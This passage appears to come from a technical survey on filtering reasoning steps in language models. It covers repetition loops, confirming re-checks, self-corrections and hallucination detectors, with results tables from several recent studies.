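
Exact checking is most worthwhile when a problem has many interacting constraints and few ways to state them, as in timetables and logic puzzles. On the algebra questions, which lack that structure, SymStep without hints scored 23 percentage points below an ordinary chain. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to the rigid format, which added work but gave the propagator little to do.

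## Loops, re-checking and self-correction in reasoning models

Reasoning models often restate the problem, redo a calculation to check it, and write things like "wait, that is wrong" before changing course. A repetition filter would reject many of the restatements and re-checks, and a contradiction check would reject many of the corrections. Some of those rejections would help, because these models can get stuck repeating the same few sentences until they reach their output limit, but others would remove steps that would have led to the right answer.

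### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, and at 1, it draws tokens with the probabilities it computed.

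In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, which has 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

Six models appear in both studies. The first column of figures comes from Pipis and colleagues. The other columns come from Duan and colleagues, who used a sampling configuration they call "balanced".

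| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025, temperature 0 | AIME 2025, balanced | LoopBench, numerical loops | LoopBench, statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 7% | 17% | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 7% | 14% | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 24% | 6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 3% | 28% | 13% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 3% | 30% | 12% |

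The large gap between the two AIME columns probably comes mostly from the sampling settings, since Pipis and colleagues found that loops became rarer in every model as temperature rose. Closed models did better on LoopBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both with extended thinking, looped on about 5% of the problems. Nearly all of the loops were numerical. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

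Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping. The results partly agree, because the total looping rate on LoopBench also falls with size for the R1-Distill-Qwen models, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. The rate for the Qwen3 models stays near 30% at every size.

A repetition filter would act on the first repeat instead of the twentieth, so it would also flag legitimate repetition. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their definition of a loop to a run of 10 that appears 10 times, QwQ-32B's measured loop rate rose from 4% to 49%. They read the additional flagged responses, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

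Some calculations require exact repetition. To write 1/7 as a decimal, long division starts with "10 divided by 7 is 1, remainder 3". After six digits the remainder is 1, so the seventh step is identical to the first. A model that has to give 12 decimal places needs all six steps twice, and a repetition filter would reject the second round.

### What keeps a loop going

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to gaps in what a model has learned. Their best evidence comes from OpenThinker3, two small models trained on reasoning chains from QwQ-32B. At temperature 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher, so the higher rate suggests that the student learned imperfectly.

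To study the causes, they trained small models on an artificial maze. A walk begins at a start point, reaches a junction with several paths, and has to find the one that leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right path is hard. A model that can't tell n paths apart spreads the 0.7 evenly over them, so each path has a probability of

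0.7 / n

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to returning to the start and splits the other 0.7 equally among the paths forward. With two paths, each gets 0.35, so at temperature 0 the model still moves forward. With three, each gets about 0.23, so it returns to the start every time, even though moving forward is more likely overall. In a written chain of reasoning, the easy return might be restating a known fact, and the hard choice might be the next idea in a proof.

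If a repetition filter rejects every return, the model therefore picks one of the n paths at random when it samples again. With five paths, the filter replaces a harmless repeat with a new step that is wrong four times out of five. Similarly, in the maze experiments, the five-path model looped much less at higher temperatures, but its accuracy only reached about 20%, the same as guessing.

Accuracy rose to 72% at temperature 1 when the training walks also included wrong turns and returns from dead ends. Leaving a loop therefore helps a model that can recognize a dead end and back out of it. A strict repetition filter could hinder this, because backing out means returning to a point the chain has already visited.

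Loops can also arise when several options are equally reasonable. In another version of the maze, the training walks chose among the five paths at random until they found the goal. The trained model slightly favored some paths, and these preferences persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature 0 it kept returning to the same path and reached the goal only 44% of the time. Sampling at any of the higher temperatures tested nearly eliminated these failures, raising the success rate to about 99%.

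The persistence is more than a reaction to the repeated text. At temperature 0 the model never took its second choice at the junction, but that choice was still the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Deleting repeats from the chain would probably leave some of this preference in place.

Once a loop has started, the repeated text strengthens it. Pipis and colleagues observed that models became more confident in the next repetition with each round. Duan and colleagues found that attention shifts increasingly to the recent, repetitive text, and that the model's internal state becomes almost identical from one round to the next. These findings are the best argument for rejecting repeats before they become part of the text.

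### Whether a fresh sample escapes

Regenerating a step at temperature 0 is almost pointless because the same text leads to the same step. At higher temperatures, the result depends on whether the model has a better continuation available. Pipis and colleagues tested this on one AIME problem, which pairs 12 letters into two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student model, kept restating that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. They cut its chain just before the final loop and sampled continuations from both the student and its teacher. GPT-5 judged whether the continuations contained at least one key insight.

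| Continuations from the same point | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Looped at temperature 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contained an insight at temperature 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Contained an insight at temperature 1 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

At temperature 0.7, eight attempts by the student would have only a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of producing an insight. At temperature 1 the chance is 75%, but the program would still have to recognize the useful attempt. One attempt by the teacher has a 68% chance. Handing a blocked step to a stronger model therefore looks much better than asking the same model eight times.

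This is only one problem, and the continuations were 2,000 tokens long, far longer than a step. The text before the cut already contained two rounds of restating, so a filter that had run from the beginning might have left the student in a better position.

A new sample can also repeat the old step in different words. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of looping chains by the model's internal state and found that the groups began to recur before the wording repeated exactly. Embeddings are more likely than word overlap to catch this early stage. But if the model can't produce a different step, a filter that catches every rewording only triggers the fallback sooner.

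Other loops repeat a mistake. In a second AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It correctly found that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then called the last of these digits E and required the other three alone to add up to 18. This forces E to be 0, which isn't one of the digits. The model detected the conflict, started again and made the same mistake at least five more times. A repetition filter could block the restarts, but the model would still have to go back and correct the faulty sum.

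In *NeuReasoner*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) change the model's input instead of resampling its output. Small classifiers monitor selected neurons for patterns that accompany errors or stagnation. When they detect one, the program inserts a special token. The model has learned from rewritten examples to respond to this token by diagnosing and correcting the problem. They report performance gains of up to 27% and 20–63% fewer tokens, but the system also shortens reasoning on easy problems, so these totals don't show how well it breaks loops. Unlike a filter, the system leaves repeated steps in the text.

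### Predicting a loop

Duan and colleagues found that statement loops tend to follow an impasse, at which the model writes many sentences that begin with words like "But" or "Wait". They used this to predict loops before the text repeats. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score xᵢ based on the model's internal state, and a running total accumulates the scores that are higher than normal:

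Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in chains that don't loop. The program raises an alarm if S stays above a limit for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and the alarm requires two sentences in a row. If the scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, S is 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, so the alarm comes at the fourth sentence. The effect of a single high score would soon fade if normal scores followed it.

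Across eight models, the method predicted 64–76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal chains. Without the rule about several sentences in a row, it caught a few more loops, but its false alarm rate rose to 40–62%.

Those rates come from test sets in which about half the chains looped. Qwen3-8B had statement loops on about 10% of LoopBench problems, and the method caught 64% of its loops and raised false alarms on 30% of its normal chains. In 1,000 chains from Qwen3-8B, it would catch about 67 loops and interrupt about 269 normal chains, so four out of five alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the program only raises the temperature for the next few sentences, but such an alarm would be a poor reason to stop the chain.

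### Re-checks that only confirm earlier work

A re-check repeats earlier work on purpose. After "Selling 70 of the 120 rolls leaves 50", a reasoning model may write "Wait, let me double-check. 120 minus 70 is 50, so that's correct." Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, call this a self-affirmation reflection, a step that merely affirms what came before. They found that models start these steps with less confidence than other reflections. Their method sets the probability of "wait" to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold blocks more re-checks.

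The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, with the change in length in brackets. The last column covers only AIME 2024, the hardest of the four.

| Model | Unchanged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.9 | AIME 2024, unchanged → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.9% | 65.2% (−7%) | 64.2% (−19%) | 31.7% → 28.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 81.3% | 82.8% (−5%) | 80.2% (−17%) | 50.8% → 47.1% |
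| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88.2% | 89.0% (−1%) | 87.2% (−12%) | 70.4% → 66.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 92.2% (−3%) | 91.2% (−10%) | 78.3% → 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.5% | 92.3% (−3%) | 91.9% (−8%) | 80.4% → 78.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe the output as shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, and that's fair for moderate thresholds. At 0.7, the four larger models wrote 6–14% less, and their average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. The largest reduction, 19% for the smallest model, came with a drop in accuracy. At 0.9, accuracy fell in all five models, and it fell further on AIME. Each drop is small enough to be chance (the smallest model lost 8 correct answers out of 240), but five drops in the same direction suggest that some of the blocked re-checks were useful.

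A repetition filter would probably do more harm than the suppression method. The suppression method keeps a re-check if the model starts it with high confidence, while the filter uses only the finished step's similarity to an earlier one. A re-check that finds an error can look almost the same as one that doesn't, for the same reason that encoders label two sentences as duplicates when a one-word change reverses the meaning.

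The filter also saves fewer tokens than blocking "wait", which prevents the re-check from being written. The filter can only reject a re-check after the model has written it. If a re-check takes 30 tokens and the model tries it twice, it has generated 60 rejected tokens before the chain continues. After each rejection, the model is just as likely to start checking again.

How many steps a chain can lose without harm also depends on the model that wrote it. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained models on correct chains by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so problems. They then deleted random steps from the chains and trained again. The models trained on gpt-oss-120b's chains became much worse, while those trained on DeepSeek-R1's barely changed and sometimes improved. DeepSeek-R1 tends to branch into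 many ideas without following them far, so more of its steps are dispensable. Although the experiment concerns training data, it is a reason not to reuse one reasoning model's filter threshold for another.

### Contradictions that a model means to write

Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, tested eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of evidence, as in a diagnosis or a murder mystery. A language model then judged each step of the written reasoning. Its instructions separate three events that a contradiction check could easily confuse:

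| Event | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved contradiction | A later step contradicts an earlier claim, and the model never acknowledges it | "The shop closed at five", then "She bought it there at six" |
| Backtracking | The model recognizes an error in its own reasoning and changes direction | "I misread the receipt. The shop closed at seven" |
| Elimination | The model considers a candidate and rejects it on the evidence | "Could it be Ed? No, he had already left" |

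Only an unresolved contradiction is clearly a fault. The judge reads the whole chain, so it can tell whether the model returned to the problem. A check that runs while the model is still reasoning may be unable to distinguish an unresolved contradiction from the start of a correction.

Explicit corrections can be very rare. GPT-5.6-Luna backtracked in 1 of 684 chains. In one murder mystery, the judge found three unresolved contradictions in four steps by the same model, which called one man a likely suspect and then named another as its answer. A contradiction check would have few corrections to damage in chains like these, but it could damage many more in reasoning models that write "wait" every few sentences.

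Incorrect chains contained more unresolved contradictions from their first steps onwards, which supports checking early. They also contained more backtracking around the middle. Hard problems probably lead to both more corrections and more failures, so this doesn't mean that corrections cause wrong answers. Salimi and colleagues read samples of the judge's output but didn't systematically measure its accuracy.

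Another of their tests measured how often changing an answer helps. The models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. Seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went the other way, so forbidding all changes would have left five fewer correct final answers. These numbers are small, and new evidence prompted the changes, whereas a model correcting itself within a reasoning chain usually has no new evidence.

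### Proofs that assume what they refute

A proof by contradiction needs a conflict to reach its conclusion:

1. "Suppose there is a largest whole number, N."
2. "N + 1 is also a whole number, and it is larger than N."
3. "So there is no largest whole number."

A contradiction check should reject the second step because it conflicts with the first. If the check misses that conflict, it should reject the third step. Making the classifier more accurate only makes it more likely to block the proof.

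The program has to treat the first step as a supposition. It could then allow a conflict with that step, mark the supposition as refuted, and stop comparing later steps with anything that depended on it. A proof by cases needs similar treatment, since each new case should replace the last one without counting as a contradiction of it. A conflict under a supposition can also come from an arithmetic slip, and the program would then wrongly mark the supposition as refuted.

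A chain of reasoning can also become an unplanned proof by contradiction. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the step "E must be 0" conflicted with the accepted fact that E is 2, 4, 6 or 8. That step followed correctly from a faulty sum and was the only sign that the sum was wrong, but a contradiction check would have deleted the step and kept the sum.

### A correction that the check rejects

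Suppose the problem is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:10, with a 25-minute stop on the way. For how many minutes is it moving?" The journey takes 210 minutes, so the answer is 185. The thresholds are again 0.90 for similarity and 0.80 for contradiction, and the scores are invented.

| Step | Candidate | Highest cosine similarity | Highest contradiction probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
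| 1 | "From 9:40 to 13:10 is 4 hours 30 minutes, or 270 minutes." | none yet | 0.05 | Accept, though false |
| 2 | "Taking off the 25-minute stop leaves 245 minutes." | 0.70 | 0.04 | Accept, though false |
| 3 | "Wait, that is wrong. From 9:40 to 13:10 is 3 hours 30 minutes, or 210 minutes." | 0.88 | 0.97 | Reject: contradiction |
| 3, second attempt | "From 9:40 to 12:40 is 3 hours, and 30 minutes more makes 210 minutes." | 0.82 | 0.93 | Reject: contradiction |
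| 3, third attempt | "So the train is moving for 245 minutes." | 0.85 | 0.03 | Accept: wrong answer |

The model corrected its own mistake twice, and the check rejected the correction both times. Suppose the model writes a correction in 70% of attempts at step 3 and the wrong answer in the other 30%. Without the check, the wrong answer gets through 30% of the time. If the check rejects every correction and the program allows eight attempts, that probability rises to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Allowing more attempts raises it further, because each one is another chance for the model to write the wrong answer.

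### Making room for corrections

The simplest fix is to exempt any step that openly corrects an earlier one. The first attempt at step 3 would then pass. But the next step, "Taking 25 from 210 leaves 185", contradicts step 2, which gave 245, and has no "wait" to mark it as a correction, so the exemption wouldn't cover it. The check would reject it and the chain would be stuck again.

The program therefore also has to withdraw the older step and everything built on it. Here the correction replaces step 1, and step 2 is withdrawn too because it used the 270 minutes. Linking each step to its premises, as *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* does, would show which steps depend on the one being replaced. The program would then compare "Taking 25 from 210 leaves 185" only with the problem and the correction, and accept it. It's safer to remove the withdrawn steps from the model's input as well,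 since errors left there can cause mistakes in later steps. If they are removed, the program would keep only the new claim from the correction, because "that is wrong" would no longer refer to anything.

Automatically exempting marked corrections from a contradiction check is risky because models also make false corrections. After looping several times on the problem about divisibility by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote that it had found its earlier mistake. It then changed a correct equation, replacing the total of 36 for all eight digits with 36 − E. Rejecting that step would have been correct, but the exemption would have let it through.

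When a model marks a correction, it is better to test both versions. In the train example, the program could ask a separate copy of the model only how many minutes there are between 9:40 and 13:10, without showing it either answer. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a model often answers correctly when asked a question outside the chain. For arithmetic, a few lines of code would give the correct answer. If neither test is possible, the program can continue the chain from both versions and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computation for the remaining steps.

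## Errors that pass both filters

A step can be new, agree with everything before it and still be false, like "Half of 50 is 20" in the bakery chain. Having the model write the step again and comparing the two versions can catch such errors, since it may write 25 the second time. This misses any error the model makes every time, and a missed error can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

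### Comparing two versions of a sentence

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had four language models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. They then processed each sentence in three stages:

1. A program extracts a fact from the sentence and removes its last part, leaving a gap such as "He; was born; ___". The model writes a new sentence to fill the gap. It has the preceding sentences in its input, but not the original one.
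2. A language model explains whether the two sentences contradict each other, then answers yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the language model removes the conflicting detail from the original sentence and keeps the rest.

The program repeats this three times and deletes any sentence that still fails. In a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman, ChatGPT gave his year of birth as 1955 and then as 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both were wrong. The revised sentence kept only the claim that he was born in the United States.

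The table shows the results with ChatGPT as the detector and reviser.

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences that a second version contradicted | Flagged pairs that were real contradictions | Real contradictions found | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 19.0% | 72.9% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
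| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

The revised texts had at least 95% as many contradiction-free sentences as the originals, so the method didn't succeed by deleting most of the text. The detector has to be a capable model, since Vicuna-13B found only 25% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text. Detection also used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the original description.

The last column measures contradictions rather than false statements, and removing a contradiction doesn't make the rest of the sentence true. Deleting the disputed detail was still sensible, because both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, so keeping either one would often have left an error. Details are harder to delete from a reasoning chain. For example, the bakery problem can't be solved without some value for half of 50.

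### Why a second version reveals more

A model tends to write steps that agree with those already in its input. A second version of the same step, written without the first in the input, is more informative because the two versions will often differ if the model is unsure of a detail.

Suppose the model gives a particular value with probability p each time. The chance that at least one of k further versions gives a different value is

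1 − pᵏ

If the probability p that a further version repeats a wrong value is 0.3, one further version differs 70% of the time. If p is 0.95, one differs only 5% of the time, and ten versions reveal a difference only 40% of the time. If p is 1, the versions never differ. The same calculation applies to correct values, so a disagreement is a sign that the model is uncertain, but it doesn't show which version is wrong.

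The repetition filter also has to compare versions of the step where the error enters. Once the bakery chain contains "Half of 50 is 20", every version of the next step starts from that mistake, so most will probably agree that 30 rolls are left.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in long factual answers by four Qwen3 models. The study used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A program groups the samples by meaning. If sᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

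H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

H is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more meanings. It was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common, so H was worse at detecting the more common kind of error.

### Errors that every sample repeats

This method can't catch some mistakes, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how training contributes to these errors by putting 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

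A wrong answer counted as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The instruction-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. When ten more answers were sampled for each of those questions, 68.4% of the confident errors came back identical. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for instruction-trained ones, about the same as guessing.

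Most errors are less persistent than this. The instruction-trained models made confident errors on only 2.5–9.3% of the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset. That figure excludes errors that recur in different words.

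Comparing samples can still perform poorly overall. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an ROC-AUC of 0.595, and comparisons modelled on SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that tests whether samples agree, reached 0.579. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested SelfCheckGPT on reasoning chains from a 14-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.51 to 0.57 on mathematics, science and questions that combine several facts. The paper's own detector, which uses the model's internal activations, scored 0.73 to 0.76.

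Rewording the question may expose errors that resampling repeats. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. For a reasoning step, a program could ask for "50 divided by 2" instead of "half of 50". An error that recurs in every wording would still pass, because the answers would not disagree.

### What a wrong attempt does to the next one

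In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong solutions in a model's input affect its next attempt. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, code and puzzles, using only problems for which strong open models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. Each model attempted the problems from scratch, then again with one or two of the incorrect solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them first.

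The table shows accuracy on 13 AIME 2025 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

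Across the tasks, wrong solutions in the prompt typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The strongest models lost much less, and nothing on some problem sets, so newer models may be more resistant. On one set of competition problems, two of the small models did slightly better with the wrong solutions.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, to test whether models were copying the mistakes. A program can represent each solution as a tree of calculations and count the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong one were closer to it than solutions they wrote from scratch, so the models were reusing parts of the faulty approach.

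Labelling the solution as wrong didn't restore accuracy. Even when GPT-OSS-20B identified the solution as incorrect, it remained much less accurate than when it solved the problem from scratch. The two Nemotron models recovered better, and sometimes exceeded their original accuracy. These results are a good reason for the filter-and-regenerate loop to delete a rejected step instead of leaving it in the text with a warning, but deletion can't help with an error that the filters accept.

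Cheng and colleagues also tried having the model clean up the wrong solution before using it. In one method, the model revised the solution. In the other, it planned an approach without seeing the solution, then kept only the steps that it judged correct and useful. The table below averages their results for six open models. In both methods, the model made its final attempt without being told to check the solution again, so the second row also shows results without that instruction.

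| Input | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 59.2% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| Problem and wrong solution | 48.6% | 28.9% | 52.1% |
| Problem and revised solution | 59.3% | 36.0% | 62.2% |
| Problem and filtered solution | 57.5% | 54.4% | 60.9% |

Revision restored average accuracy in mathematics but recovered only about a quarter of the loss in science. Filtering recovered nearly all of the loss in both, but only about half in code. Some failures are not visible in these averages. For example, GPT-OSS-20B reached 45.8% in mathematics with filtering, compared with 58.6% when it started from scratch. Both methods at least doubled the computation, and on average neither did meaningfully better than discarding the solution and starting again. Starting again takes less computation, but a program can only choose it if it can detect that the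 solution is wrong.

Training also helped. The researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B to check an earlier solution and start over if it was wrong. With one wrong solution in the prompt, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached when solving from scratch. Accuracy on three other contests rose by 2 to 7 points, but the model became worse at using correct solutions.

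These experiments used complete wrong solutions, so a single false step might do less damage. The effects of Jia and Mu's altered steps ranged from slight to severe depending on the task. Chakrabarti's study of factual answers is closer to the case of one accepted error. It compared the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim with the chance after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest of four Qwen3 models to 1.71 in the largest, where the chance was 29% after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one. Differences in topic difficulty could produce the same pattern, but the effect remained in answers that contained both kinds of claim.

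### A wrong step and a chain that has gone wrong

Lu and colleagues study streaming detection, which means detecting hallucinations while the model is still writing. At every step, they check whether the step introduces false or unsupported information and whether the reasoning so far has come to depend on such information. In the bakery chain, only step 3 introduces an error, but the reasoning in steps 4 to 6 depends on that error.

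Lu and colleagues collected about 10,000 chains from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 answered both questions for every step. The researchers removed inconsistent labels, and human experts reviewed a sample.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that introduce an error | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Steps at which the chain has gone wrong | 59.0% | 50.7% | 27.6% |
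| Chains with a wrong final answer | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |

Subtracting the first row from the second shows that at least 14–20% of all steps introduced no new error but followed an earlier one in the same chain. A filter that compares each step with those already accepted would be unlikely to reject these steps.

The researchers then trained small classifiers to answer the two questions from each model's internal activations. For individual steps, the ROC-AUC was 0.88 for Llama, 0.87 for Qwen and 0.93 for DeepSeek. Accuracy was 80%, 79% and 93%, but always answering "no error" would be right about 61%, 64% and 86% of the time. For the state of the chain, the ROC-AUC was 0.87 to 0.88 across all steps. At the last step, where the classifier in effect judges the final answer, it was 0.73, 0.81 and 0.92.

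Early errors were the hardest to find. In Llama's chains, the classifiers found only about a third of the false steps in the first third of the chain, compared with more than 80% in the last third. More later steps can also build on an early error. In the chains that Lu and colleagues examined closely, the score for the whole chain rose quickly after a mistake but fell only after several correct steps. A filter using this score would therefore probably keep rejecting sound steps for a while after a correction. Lu and colleagues left regeneration to future work.

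These classifiers can detect errors that comparing sentences would not reveal, but their training relied on information from outside the model. Another model labeled the training data using information about whether the final answer was correct.

### Hallucinated steps behind correct answers

A correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models that answered questions about a passage. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to label sentences of reasoning as hallucinated if the passage contradicted them or didn't support them.

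| Model | Hallucinated sentences, correct answers | Hallucinated sentences, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 19.7% |

The DeepSeek model's answers were faithful to the passage 67% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning chains had no hallucinated sentences. Some flagged sentences were irrelevant or merely linked two ideas. When the researchers counted only the steps that contributed most to the answer, 39% of the chains were free of hallucination.

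To test whether these errors mattered, Nie and colleagues took correctly answered questions with hallucinated reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false statements. The DeepSeek model gave an unfaithful answer to 59.5% of the new questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. Those rates overstate the usual risk, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case and the researchers kept the one that produced the most errors. But they show that a false step can reflect a misreading that causes wrong answers to other questions.

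Errors that pass both filters are a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training can reinforce false steps that happen to precede a correct answer. When Nie and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model this way, its answers became more faithful to the passage, but its reasoning became less faithful.

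Their alternative, FaithRL, comes closer than any other system here to combining the two filters with regeneration, although it does so during training:

- A classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. At the first unsupported sentence, the program cuts the chain and has the model continue from the supported part.
- Both versions count in training. If the original scores −1 and the new version scores 1, the shared beginning gets an average of 0, so the model learns from the difference between the two endings.
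- When the answer is correct, each supported sentence earns 1 and each unsupported one earns −1.
- A supported sentence loses part of its reward if its embedding similarity to an earlier sentence is above 0.9. The penalty is 0.2 the first time the chain returns to that sentence, 0.4 the second time, and so on until the reward reaches 0.
- A separate penalty applies to repeated sequences of words.

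The embedding penalty was needed because rewarding supported sentences encouraged the model to write true sentences that added nothing. A strict entailment check creates the same incentive.

The table gives averages for the DeepSeek model over five sets of questions. The accuracy score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Training | Faithful answers | Answer accuracy |
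|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| FaithRL without cutting and resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% |
| FaithRL without the penalty for repeated words | 74.1% | 54.7% |
| FaithRL without the embedding penalty | 77.9% | 61.1% |

FaithRL also reduced hallucinated sentences from 21.0% to 7.5% in chains with correct answers, and from 40.6% to 13.9% in other chains. Cutting and resampling contributed most to the scores in the table. The embedding penalty added only one or two points, so the case for filtering by similarity remains weak even here. The classifier also had an advantage over an ordinary contradiction check, because it required each sentence to be supported by a passage containing the relevant facts.

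### Whether detectors read the reasoning

Detectors that work on whole chains can appear to evaluate the reasoning when they are only comparing final answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. The first replaces every final answer with the correct answer, and the second deletes the sentences that state the answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and the detector must still predict whether the original response was right.

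Eight detectors were tested on chains from five models, and each detector received ten chains per problem. Semantic entropy and a simpler method that counts identical answers both scored exactly 0.50 for every model and dataset once all the answers were correct, because they use only the answers. RACE, a detector designed to assess reasoning as well as answers, was unstable. On science questions with one model, its ROC-AUC was 0.24 when the answers were replaced and 0.59 when they were deleted.

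The table averages the results over the five models after the program deleted the answer sentences.

| Detector | Tracking swapped objects | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of contradiction, by NLI | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| TRACT | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

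The NLI and cosine detectors use the same kinds of signal as the two filters, but they compare different chains for one problem instead of steps within a chain. On the first three datasets, the detectors' average scores were similar whether the program replaced the answers or deleted them, so the scores didn't depend mainly on the final answer. But the detectors were clearly useful only in mathematics, because in other subjects agreement between the chains was a weak sign of whether the answer was right.

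TRACT, the researchers' own detector, did better without testing any logic. It measures features such as how often a chain contains questions, whether hedging increases, how step lengths vary and how many words the ten chains share. These are signs of difficulty, and a model that confidently repeats a false claim may show none of them. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't prove that a detector checks individual steps.

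### When agreement needs outside evidence

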